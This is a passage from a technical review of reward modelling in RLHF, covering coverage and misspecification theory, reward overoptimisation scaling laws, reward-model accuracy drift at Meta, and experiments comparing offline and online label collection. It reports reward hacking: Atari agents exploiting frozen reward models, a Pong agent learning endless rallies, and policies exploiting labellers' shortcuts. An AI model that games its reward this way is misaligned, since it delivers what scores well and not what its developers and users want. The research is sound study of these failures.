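| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.6 | 83% |

The top row shows the true function. The bottom row shows the solution that gradient descent reaches if both parameters start at zero, because each update changes b three times as much as it changes a. This solution's loss on comparisons between lengths 2 and 3 is 1.354 nats, worse than the 1.044 nats of the model without a squared term. The model class now includes the true function, but other functions in the class fit the training data equally well.

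Misspecification and poor coverage therefore call for different remedies. With a misspecified model, the offline objective has a single minimum in the wrong place, whereas with poor coverage it has many minima, and details of training such as the starting values determine which one is reached. A few comparisons between lengths 2 and 3 would fix the coverage problem, but they would barely move the misspecified model's minimum, which is a compromise across all the data.

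The number of comparisons needed depends on sampling error. If 10 of 100,000 comparisons pair lengths 2 and 3, the majority of those 10 will favour the wrong response about 3% of the time. If there is only one such comparison, it will favour the wrong response 27% of the time, and the other 99,999 won't correct it.

In *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) turn this into a condition that a developer can compute. For each comparison, they take the direction in parameter space that most changes the predicted gap, and they build a matrix from these directions. Its smallest eigenvalue measures how much information the data contains about the parameter direction it covers least. If this eigenvalue is above zero, the error in the parameters shrinks to zero as the data grows, even for nonlinear reward models, provided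 their scores are suitably smooth. If it is zero, the bound gives no guarantee. In the example, the eigenvalue is zero when all the comparisons are between lengths 1 and 2, and about 0.06 when half are between lengths 2 and 3 instead. The proof assumes realisability, and they leave the misspecified case open.

They also tested the idea on a simulated running robot, with a reward model of only 84 parameters. Trained on 100 comparisons, it predicted 73% of all the preferences correctly. Adding 50 randomly chosen samples raised this to 77%, whereas adding 50 chosen to increase the smallest eigenvalue raised it to 96%. This is one small task with simulated preferences, and finding the eigenvalue takes a lot of computation for a large network, but the two sets of 50 gave very different results.

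### Measuring coverage

Most theory summarises coverage in a coefficient that limits how much larger the reward model's error can be on new data than on old data. The simplest such coefficient is the largest ratio between the new policy's probability for a response and the old policy's. If no response becomes more than C times as likely, the average size of the reward model's error grows by at most a factor of C.

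Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use a milder coefficient, the root mean square of this ratio under the old distribution. They prove that

|average learned reward − average true reward| ≤ coefficient × √(mean squared error on old data)

for rewards between 0 and 1, where both averages are over the new policy's responses. Suppose that the starting policy writes length 3 in 1% of its responses and splits the rest evenly between lengths 1 and 2. The reward model scores lengths 1 and 2 correctly but gives length 3 a reward of 1 instead of 0. Its mean squared error is 0.01, with a square root of 0.1. A new policy that writes lengths 2 and 3 equally often has a coefficient of about 5, so the bound allows an error of about 0.5. The actual error is 0.5, since the learned reward averages 1 and the true reward averages one half.

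The coefficient also covers changes in prompts. Tang, Chen and He bound it by the product of a factor for prompts and a factor for responses, so factors of 2 and 5 would let the error grow up to tenfold. The weak point in practice is that they measure the error against the true reward, which can't be observed directly from comparisons.

For language models, the ratio between the probabilities that a policy and the starting policy give to a whole response can be enormous. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes global coverage, which limits this ratio for every possible policy, from local coverage, which limits it only for policies within a given KL divergence of the starting policy. Global coverage is impractical for long text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens, so the starting policy must give at least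 one of them a probability below 10^−469. For a policy that always writes that response, the ratio is above 10^469.

Local coverage is more plausible, but a KL limit alone does not guarantee it. Best-of-60,000 sampling has a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the starting policy, and it cannot make any response more than 60,000 times as likely. Another policy with the same divergence could produce, 10% of the time, a single response that the starting policy almost never produced, with a probability ratio above 10^43. KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio, so a ratio that large on a tenth of the responses adds only about 10 nats.

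Song and colleagues use this distinction to explain part of the gap between DPO and RLHF. They prove that DPO needs global coverage, because its loss constrains the policy only on responses like those in the dataset, and the policy can still put probability on others. RLHF with a frozen reward model needs only local coverage if the scores are bounded, because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's own responses. When they added such a penalty to DPO, without any new labels, the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summaries rose from 44% to 50%, and its KL divergence fell from 69 to 49 nats.

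Those divergences also show how loose the ratio-based bounds are. At 49 nats, a typical response is around 10^21 times more likely than under the starting policy. A bound multiplied by that number is too large to rule out any error, yet the policy won half of its comparisons. The ratio uses the probabilities of exact strings of words, so it doesn't account for reward models generalising between similar responses.

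Zhu and colleagues measure coverage in a way that allows for generalisation. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and their concentrability coefficient depends on whether the comparisons vary the features that matter for the target policy. With length and squared length as features, comparing length 1 with 2 and 1 with 3 is enough to predict the preference between 2 and 3. Song and colleagues prove a related result, that DPO with such features can correctly raise the probability of a best response missing from the data. But this kind of coverage depends on the realisability condition. The same two features give length 4 a score 3 below that of length 3 without any comparison involving length 4, and that prediction relies on the assumption that preferences follow a quadratic curve.

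### Why theory prescribes pessimism

When several reward functions are consistent with a fixed dataset, a developer can judge each policy by its worst case among them. Zhu and colleagues' method collects all the parameter values that fit the comparisons about as well as the best fit does. It rates each policy by the lowest reward that any of these values would give it and picks the policy with the highest rating.

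In the example with comparisons of lengths 1 and 2 only, suppose the developer limits b to between −2 and 2. Length 2 beats length 1 by 1 whatever b is, while the advantage of length 3 over length 1 is 2 + 2b, which ranges from −2 to 6. The pessimistic choice is therefore length 2, which is correct. But the pessimistic choice would be the same if people liked length 3 best, so pessimism guarantees only that the result is nearly as good as the best policy that the data covers.

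Zhu and colleagues prove that the ordinary fit has no such guarantee. In their example, four actions have true rewards of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. All but one of the comparisons are between the two worst actions, and the remaining one is between the actions worth −1 and 0. The worse action wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the fitted model treats a feature shared by the two worst actions as desirable, and the policy picks one of them. The expected shortfall stays at 0.1 or more no matter how many comparisons are added, because the extra ones are all between the two worst actions. The pessimistic method discounts the feature whose estimate depends on one label. It can still find the best action, even though that action appears in no comparison, because the feature that makes it better than the action worth 0 also separates the two worst actions, which the dataset compares many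 times.

Searching over every plausible reward function is impractical for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty has part of the same effect because it keeps the policy near the responses in the data. Song and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because the probability ratio can be very large for some responses even when the KL divergence is modest.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that the ordinary fit suffices with a fixed dataset that covers a single policy, if the KL penalty counts as part of the goal. When scores lie between 0 and 1, the policy that best balances score against the penalty can make no response more than exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under the starting policy, whatever the reward model's errors. Zhu and colleagues' example has no penalty, so its policy can move entirely to a bad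 action.

The two results are compatible, and which one matters depends on β. With β = 0.1, the largest possible ratio is about 22,000. With β = 0.01, it is above 10^43. Wu and colleagues' bound for online learning grows in proportion to the same exponential, so its guarantee is of little use when the penalty is weak. The proof also assumes that the model class contains the true preferences. Chen and colleagues give a linear example in which even the pessimistic method has no useful guarantee, because the data leaves one direction unmeasured.

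### Low error and a bad policy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on held-out comparisons. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) shows that a sufficiently low average error ensures low regret if the data gives every possible behaviour some probability. Regret here means how far the trained policy's true reward falls short of the best policy's. However, for any fixed level of error above zero, there are realistic data distributions for which a reward model meets that level and still leads to a policy with high regret. This happens when some bad policy behaves in ways that are rare in the data, because a reward model can then be badly wrong about that behaviour with almost no increase in its average error.

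Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the starting policy's responses has length 3, and the rest are split equally between lengths 1 and 2. The reward model scores lengths 1 and 2 correctly but gives length 3 a score of 2 instead of 0. Its average error on these responses is 0.002. With no KL penalty, the policy that maximizes this reward model's score produces only responses of length 3, so its true reward is 0.

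Fluri and colleagues show that similar failures persist with a penalty, and the example shows why. With β = 0.1, the trained policy writes length 3 in 98% of its responses. Raising β to 1 reduces this to 0.4%, but it does so by blocking most of the improvement as well, so the policy writes the good length 2 only 73% of the time, up from 50%.

A similar problem can arise when a reward mixes true quality with a feature that is only correlated with it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a case in which the reward looks predictive in training, but optimising it lowers the share of responses that people accept because the correlation changes after deployment.

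Data that covers one policy's behaviour well does not necessarily cover another's, even if the developer collected it while training the first policy. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2022) used learned reward models to train new, randomly initialised policies. They call the resulting failures relearning failures. A new policy may try behaviour that the original policy had abandoned or never tried, so successfully training one policy is weak evidence that a reward model has captured the goal.

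### When people judge differently

Covariate shift assumes that people would judge a given pair the same way in both datasets. This fails if, for example, hired labellers prefer length 2 to length 3 by 73% to 27% and the product's customers prefer the reverse. The model with the squared term can fit either group exactly. If it is fitted to the labellers, its loss on the customers' comparisons of these two lengths is 1.044 nats. More labels from the same people or wider coverage would not reduce this loss. Reweighting old examples does not help either, because it changes how often each response appears but not the labels.

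When opinions are divided, a small change in the mix of labellers can change which response scores highest. Munos and colleagues describe three types of people whose combined preferences form a cycle. When all three types are equally common, the responses tie. If one type becomes slightly rarer, one response scores highest, and if it becomes slightly more common, a different response does. A policy that maximises the score would switch completely between the two. A KL penalty would soften the switch, since nearly equal scores would then produce nearly equal changes in probability.

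The online objective reflects such changes only if the new labels come from the people whose preferences the developer cares about. New comparisons from the same hired labellers would cover the latest responses but would not reflect the customers' views.

### Do larger models leave only coverage?

Misspecification might disappear as reward models grow, because a network with billions of parameters can represent far more than a linear function of length. If it can represent nearly any scoring rule, only poor coverage should give the two objectives different solutions.

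This is probably right for misspecification caused by too little capacity. Munos and colleagues found that larger preference models were more accurate, but that accuracy improved relatively little between 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. This is consistent with capacity no longer being the main limit on their summarisation task, though noisy labels or too few labels would produce the same pattern.

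Other kinds of misspecification do not depend on the model's size. A scalar reward model of any size cannot represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. It also cannot separate two groups of people who disagree if its input does not include who is judging. It instead fits a blend of their views, which changes with the mix of people and responses in the data.

Even when the problem was too little capacity, adding more may only replace misspecification with poor coverage. Adding the squared term to the length model made the model class correct, but when the training data compared only responses of lengths 1 and 2, the loss on the new policy's responses rose from 1.044 to 1.354. A large pretrained network may score responses outside the data more sensibly than a quadratic curve does, because it has learned from other text which responses resemble each other. The offline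 loss cannot be used to check this, because it is the same however the model scores those responses.

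## How much accuracy does a reward model lose as the policy changes?

Measuring a reward model's accuracy after the policy changes requires new judgements of the current policy's responses. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports such measurements for the language models that Meta trained to play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. On one type of data, Meta's reward models predicted about 72% of annotators' preferences in the newest batch they had trained on and about 58% in the next batch, where guessing would get 50%. The conversations and the annotators' task also changed between batches, so the drop may not be due to the policy alone.

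### Prompts, responses and judgements

Prompts change when people use a system for new things. In September 2024, Meta's characters began generating images, at first only on request and later without being asked, which produced conversations unlike those in the earlier data. In chat, the policy also changes its own prompts, because the prompt for each reply includes the policy's earlier replies.

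Training changes a policy's responses by making some of them more probable. A feature of the responses can become more common even if it is absent from the text the reward model scores. When Meta removed all emojis from that text, the policy's average emoji count still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues conclude that the policy was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

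The label people would give the same pair of replies can change. After one version of the policy overused emojis, Meta adjusted its guidelines for annotators, who might then have switched their preference from the livelier of two replies to the other.

The KL divergence measures how far the responses have moved, and computing it takes no labels. However, it doesn't account for new prompts or new judgements, and a large divergence need not mean large errors. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can drift in ways unrelated to quality, and that a tiny, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, so equal divergences under the two methods are not comparable.

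Accuracy on freshly labelled samples is a more direct measure. It is the share of new comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response people chose. Calibration compares the predicted probabilities with how often people make each choice. In the three-length example, the reward model fitted to lengths 1 and 2 still gives its predictions a probability of 73% when it compares lengths 2 and 3, but only 27% are right, a calibration error of 46 percentage points.

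The gap between the reward model's (proxy) scores and the true (gold) scores shows how much of an apparent improvement is real. Measuring it requires a true score for every response, which is available in simulations and in a few tasks such as games.

### Four batches at Meta

Meta's annotators produced two types of data. For static data, they read a finished conversation and ranked alternative versions of the last reply. For interactive data, they chatted with the character themselves and ranked two replies at each turn. Meta added a batch of comparisons each month from September to December 2024, and each time trained a reward model on all the data so far. The table gives each model's accuracy on the static batches.

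| Newest batch in training | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each row follows one reward model. The September model lost 15.3 points of accuracy between its newest training batch and the next batch, the October model lost 16.4, and the November model lost 10.6. On interactive data, accuracy ranged from 60.8% to 66.9% on the newest training batch and fell to between 50.3% and 54.6% on the next batch, barely better than guessing.

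The columns are more informative because the models in each column are tested on the same comparisons. The October model predicted 72.1% of October's comparisons correctly, 14.9 points more than the September model's 57.2%. So even if these comparisons were harder than September's, a model trained on that batch could predict most of them. The equivalent gains for the November and December batches are 16.8 and 12.3 points.

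Most of the September model's drop in accuracy had already appeared on October's comparisons. It did just as well on December's, although Meta had released two more versions of the policy in between. This suggests that the policy's drift was not the main cause, because drift should have kept lowering accuracy as the policy moved further from the training data.

Other things changed between batches besides the policy. Meta released one new version of the policy between each pair of batches, but the version that followed the September batch also introduced the unprompted pictures. Meta revised its questions to annotators during the project as new features and failures appeared. Some of the replies that annotators compared came from a pool of models, not just the current policy, and others came from prompting a model to rewrite a reply. The drop is therefore better read as the effect of a month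 or so of product development than of one policy update.

The later models also did slightly better on old batches than the earlier models had. The December model correctly predicted 74.2% of September's comparisons, up from 72.5%. If annotators had reversed many of their preferences, or if the network had been too small to fit all the batches, accuracy on the old ones should have fallen. The increase suggests that poor coverage was the main problem, although a 70-billion-parameter network might also learn to tell the batches apart and apply a different rule to each.

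Adding a batch raised accuracy by 12 to 17 points, which is suspiciously large. In a separate experiment, Meta had three annotators judge each comparison, then split the data into training and test sets. Training raised accuracy on single annotators' labels from 59.0% to 60.2% at best. On comparisons where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.0%. Each batch in the earlier experiment may have had patterns of its own, such as which models wrote the replies, that helped predict labels only within that batch. Some of the test comparisons may also have been in the training data, since Nie and colleagues don't explicitly say they held them out. Either problem would make the loss on the next batch look larger than it was.

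Low accuracy on the next batch did not prevent useful training. Meta released a new policy a week after the October batch, and in a test on randomly assigned users it raised depth of engagement (how much active users used the characters) by 18.2%. If its training used the October reward model, as the dates suggest, the policy was moving from October's responses towards November's, so the reward model's accuracy during training was probably between 72.1% and 55.7%.

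### Changing only the policy

Simulations can keep the task and the judge fixed, so that only the policy's behaviour changes. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play nine video games using comparisons between clips about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs, a program compared the clips and chose the one that earned more points in the game. The agent had no access to those points and learned only from the reward model.

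They then took the reward model from the best run in each game, froze it and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The frozen model did not do significantly better in any game than a reward model trained alongside its agent, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, the reward model's score rose while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the model scored too highly.

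The published curves show one run per game, and the other six games had no comparable collapse. The new agents also started from scratch, so they could try things the original agent had never done. McKinney, Duan and colleagues later described relearning failures of this kind. But the rules of the games and the standard of judgement had not changed, so a change in behaviour was enough to cause the failure.

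Gao and colleagues measured how such a failure develops with distance. They write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and fit the gold score with two formulas:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Gold scores are measured in standard deviations, with the starting policy at 0. The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n sampling reaches its highest gold score, 1, at 4 nats and falls back to 0 by 16 nats. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

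Some of the gap between proxy and gold scores would exist even without distribution shift. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent random noise, and both have normal distributions with the same variance. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then also selects for high noise, so on average the gold score rises by only half as much as the proxy score. But it would still rise whenever the proxy score rose. In the experiments the gold score eventually fell, so this kind of noise cannot be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall, and most of β, to responses outside the reward model's training data.

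On this reading, β estimates how much damage the shift does. It shrank smoothly as the reward models grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, while α stayed nearly constant under reinforcement learning. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

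The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much of the loss new labels could recover. If a developer covers the same distance in k equal stages and refits the reward model at each one, the final gold score is β × d × log k higher than it would be without refitting. Refitting does not recover the losses from noise, which lower α. The estimate assumes that α and β are the same at every stage, which Gao and colleagues left for others to test.

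### What later work added

The same curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods such as DPO, using GPT-4 win rates instead of gold scores. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Penalising length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not prevent overoptimisation.

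Gao and colleagues had found no neat rule for the size of the dataset, beyond a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons below which their reward models barely beat chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K nats, the best achievable gain in gold score is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

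M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, so the data can at best identify the top response among those. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of n responses is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, which grows very slowly. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about a quarter. This also suggests that with ten times as many comparisons, a policy can safely move about 2.3 nats further.

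The experiments tested the dependence on M by training proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger reward model with 70 billion parameters. The rule accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score when the labels had no noise, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. The theory treats the quality of each response as independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about a similar third one. Real reward models generalise, so their useful range may be wider than the theory implies. The experiments also chose among the starting policy's responses instead of training a new policy.

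### Benchmark scores and training results

Developers choosing a reward model usually start from its accuracy on a public benchmark, which is measured on a fixed set of responses. The policy in training will write different ones. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) designed *RewardBench 2* to predict results in use. It has 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. Models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

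The new scores correlated strongly with results from best-of-n sampling, but Malik and colleagues call them only a helpful signal for reinforcement learning. Distribution shift would produce this difference, since best-of-n sampling stays within a few nats of the starting policy and reinforcement learning usually goes further. They also found that the reward model and the policy should come from related base models. If they don't, results after training can be much worse, even when the reward model tops the benchmark. A related reward model may be better at telling apart the responses that the policy tends to write, and a benchmark that pools responses from 20 models would not show this advantage.

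Benchmarks for individual users' preferences have predicted policy performance even less well. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared the rankings of reward models on three such benchmarks with the rankings of the policies trained on those models. The correlations were 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37, where 1 means identical rankings. For best-of-n sampling, they were between 0.09 and 0.26. These values are all consistent with rankings of only six models, and with so few, even 0.37 could easily be chance.

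### A judge whose calibration held

In one recent experiment, a frozen judge stayed reliable throughout training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested a 26-billion-parameter judge built by their company, FuturixAI. Given a maths problem and a solution, it outputs the probability that the final answer is correct. They calibrated it by fitting two parameters to 1,024 labelled solutions from four other language models, then froze it.

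A policy with 1.7 billion parameters trained on the judge's scores for 100 steps and wrote 25,600 solutions. Agnihotri and Kapoor checked every solution against an answer key that the judge never saw. On average, the judge's probabilities were 7.4 percentage points away from the true success rates. Its mean score stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout training, with no sign that the policy was learning to exploit the judge. The policy's accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as when it trained on the answer key.

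The judge's design does not explain this stability. Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained a policy on a more ordinary judge made from the same base model. That judge was less well calibrated, with a mean score 9 to 13 points too low, but its error did not grow during training either. Something about the task or the policy seems to have kept both judges' errors from growing.

Part of the explanation is that the answers can be checked. A maths answer is right or wrong whoever reads it, so judgements can't shift, and polished prose doesn't make a wrong answer correct. The policy was also about fifteen times smaller than the judge, and Agnihotri and Kapoor acknowledge that much of the benefit may come from using a strong judge to train a weak policy. A simpler possibility is that the responses didn't change much, since the run was short and accuracy rose by less than five points.

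However, when the prompts changed, the judge overestimated how often solutions were correct, even with checkable answers and a small policy. In another run, the same policy trained on 1,758 problems that it usually failed. The judge gave the policy's solutions an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. It still ranked them fairly well, with an 89% chance of scoring a random correct solution above a random incorrect one, compared with 96% in the main run. The two calibration parameters came from problems of mixed difficulty and did not carry over to these harder ones.

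Tests on fixed responses in other subjects suggest that the judge must be able to check an answer itself to score it reliably. Before calibration, when the judge gave a solution a probability above 90% of being correct, the solution was correct 87% of the time in maths but only 74% of the time in programming. Checking a program often requires running it, which this judge could not do. A small policy probably helps for the same reason, because a much larger judge can find most of its mistakes. A run with a policy as large as the judge would test this, and Agnihotri and Kapoor say that larger policies are needed.

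## Does collecting labels during training beat a fixed dataset?

Collecting new labels during training can restore some of the accuracy that a reward model loses as the policy changes, but a developer could spend the same money on more comparisons of the starting policy's responses. A fair test therefore gives both approaches the same number of labels. One policy trains with a reward model fitted only to the starting policy's responses, another trains with a reward model that is also updated on newer responses, and a judge compares the two policies. Researchers have run such tests on games, summaries and chat since 2017. New labels made no difference in some tests, but in the most recent large one, a method that relies on them needed only a tenth as many labels as training with a fixed dataset.

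### Games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2017. Their method normally collects labels throughout training. In simulated robotics, a quarter of the comparisons show an untrained policy, and the rest show the policy as it learns. For the test, they collected every comparison at the beginning of training. A program labelled each comparison by choosing the clip with more true reward. Each robotics run used 700 labels, and each Atari run about 5,500.

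Training on early labels alone worked badly. Christiano and colleagues explain that the agent kept reaching new situations as it learned, so the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. An untrained player misses most balls, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and very few won ones. A reward model could learn from them that missing the ball is bad, but would have little evidence that getting the ball past the opponent is good.

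The starting policy in these experiments acted at random, so the fixed dataset contained very little skilled play. A language model at the start of RLHF already writes readable answers, and some of them are good. Fresh labels may therefore help language models less than they helped in the games.

Ibarz and colleagues gave the fixed approach a more favourable test by freezing reward models from successful runs, which had used up to 6,800 labels spread over training. New agents still exploited these models in three of the nine games. Agents that trained with continuing feedback sometimes exploited the reward model too, especially when the labels contained errors, but the exploitation didn't last and their game scores recovered. Once an exploit became common in an agent's play, it also appeared in the clips sent to the labeller, and the new labels corrected the reward model.

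Agents trained on labels from contractors did about as well in most games as agents trained on labels from a program, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and the agent learned to repeat those movements without making progress. New labels move a reward model towards what the labellers choose, which may differ from what the developer wants.

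### Style and summaries

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (OpenAI, 2019) compared offline and online label collection using paid labellers and the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Labellers picked the best of four responses, and the reward model learned to predict their choices. The offline version used only responses from the original model. The online version also collected labels on the policy's responses and periodically refitted the reward model.

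In two of the tasks, the model continued a passage from a book, and labellers rewarded either cheerful or vividly descriptive text. With 5,000 labels each, the online and offline policies were about equally good. Labellers split 50 to 50 between the two on cheerfulness, and 52 to 48 in favour of the online policy on description.

The online policy did better on the other two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and news articles. When both policies were trained with 60,000 labels, the online one won 64% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles, according to the table of results. The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit posts.

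Each of these percentages comes from 1,024 posts or articles, with three labellers voting on each, so sampling error is only a point or two. Differences between training runs are a bigger problem. On Reddit posts, the online policy with 60,000 labels won only 40% of its comparisons with one that had 30,000, although extra labels should not make a policy worse. If chance in training can produce that result, a single 64% win rate is weak evidence. The similar result on news articles makes the evidence somewhat stronger.

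The style tasks may have shown no difference because 5,000 labels were already enough. Offline policies trained with 20,000 labels won only 52% and 53% of comparisons against those trained with 5,000. Since four times as many labels barely helped, labels on newer responses were unlikely to help much either. The OpenAI team also cites earlier work in which language models learned to recognise sentiment from very few examples.

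Summarising left more room for improvement. The researchers checked 30 of the original model's summaries from each dataset, and only six in each set were accurate. The offline reward model therefore learned mostly from inaccurate summaries, and the offline policy often wrote inaccurate ones. When the researchers checked 30 of the online policy's summaries from each dataset, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate.

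The online policy was accurate because it mostly copied whole sentences, doing so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of Reddit comparisons and 84% of news comparisons, but they liked the first three sentences of the original text even better. The researchers suspect that some labellers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. If so, part of the online policy's advantage may have come from learning the labellers' shortcut.

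### Weekly updates at Anthropic

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested fresh labels on a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant after finding that their reward models became less reliable at high scores. In one experiment, they split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained a policy on one reward model and scored it with the other. The two reward models gave the policy similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used for training gave higher scores than the other. The true error may have been larger, since both reward models could make the same mistakes.

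Bai and colleagues blamed a shortage of high-scoring responses in the data, so they used iterated RLHF, updating the reward models and policies roughly once a week for about five weeks. They showed crowdworkers responses from several recent policies at once, partly to keep the data varied, and collected 22,000 comparisons on helpfulness.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policies to policies trained on the earlier, fixed data. But the online policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings, including a reward model that could read twice as much text at once. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with two policies and the same settings for both. One used about 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's responses. The other used the same total, made up of about 15,000 comparisons from each of three sources:

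- responses from the starting model
- responses that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several, usually 16, from the starting model
- responses from the weekly policies

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This is better evidence than the earlier summarisation result, because Bai and colleagues tried to rule out differences in data size and settings and used a much larger model. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of collecting labels during training. Data from picking the best of 16 responses requires a reward model but no retrained policy, and it might account for much of the gain. A third policy, trained on a mixture without the weekly data, would have separated the two effects.

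The group of crowdworkers also changed during the project. Bai and colleagues think its quality probably improved, so the later labels may have been more accurate. The prompts differed too, because each policy trained on prompts from its own set of comparisons.

Newer labels were also harder to predict. The final reward model, trained on all the data, agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of held-out comparisons from the starting model, 70% of those from the best-of-16 data and 67% of those from the weekly policies. Bai and colleagues attribute this decline to good responses being harder to tell apart. If people also find them harder to tell apart, later labels will be noisier, which offsets some of the benefit of collecting them on better responses.

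Meta's monthly batches provide more recent evidence from human labels, but they don't settle the question either. Nie and colleagues trained each reward model on more data than the one before, so the improvement could come from newer labels or from more of them.

### Four procedures with a simulated labeller

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compared ways of collecting up to 200,000 labels. The team started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been trained to follow instructions but had not yet gone through RLHF. The labels came from a gold reward model instead of people. That reward model was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is much larger than the Gemma model, and was trained on real human comparisons.

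This gold model chose between responses at random, using Bradley-Terry probabilities, so its labels contained some of the noise that human labels have. The gold model in Gao and colleagues' experiments always chose the response it scored higher.

The team compared four procedures:

| Procedure | Policy that writes the responses | When training happens | Pair shown to the labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
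| Offline | Starting policy | Once, after all the labels are in | Two random responses |
| Periodic | Policy from the latest round | From scratch after every 25,600 labels | Two random responses |
| Online | Current policy | After every 64 labels | Two chosen at random from 16 |
| Information-directed | Current policy | After every 64 labels | The two of 16 whose comparison the reward model is most uncertain about |

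The simulated labeller compared each trained policy with the starting policy on 1,000 new prompts. The information-directed procedure needed fewer than 20,000 labels to reach a win rate that took the offline procedure more than 200,000.

That tenfold saving reflects both fresh responses and the choice of informative pairs. Asghari and colleagues plot the win rates of all four procedures and report that the three alternatives did much better than offline training, but they state a ratio only for the information-directed procedure. According to The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, the periodic and plain online procedures improved on offline training but did not match the information-directed one. The saving from plain online training was therefore smaller than tenfold.

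The periodic procedure could not have shown any advantage at 20,000 labels, because its first round lasts for 25,600 labels and collects data the same way as the offline procedure. Shorter rounds might have brought it closer to the online procedure, but would have required retraining both models more often.

The online procedures also trained the policy differently. For each prompt, they drew 16 responses and trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as well as the pair shown to the labeller, while the offline procedure trained on two random responses. Scoring 16 responses takes computation but no extra labels, so an offline procedure could do it too, much as in Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiments. Asghari and colleagues tuned each procedure separately, which makes it less likely that they neglected the offline one. Still, an offline run that also trained on the best and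 worst of 16 responses would have better isolated the effect of the fresh labels.

Another difference was a change that kept online training stable. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Their policy update multiplies the push on a response by

(predicted probability that it beats the other response) − ½

If the reward model predicts that A beats B 73% of the time, the update gives A a push of +0.23 and B a push of −0.23. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to both numbers. With a constant of 0.05, the pushes become +0.28 and −0.18. A possible reason this helps is that lowering the probability of one response raises the probability of others, including nonsense that the policy would otherwise almost never write.

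When the policy was trained directly on new labels, without a reward model, the best version tested beat offline RLHF but did much worse than online training with a reward model. Each label covers only one pair of responses, whereas a reward model fitted to the labels can score many more responses and give the policy more to learn from.

### Choosing pairs by uncertainty

The choice of pairs to label also matters. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) suggested that the agent should help decide when it needs feedback, for example by estimating the reward model's uncertainty. The information-directed procedure uses uncertainty to choose which responses to compare.

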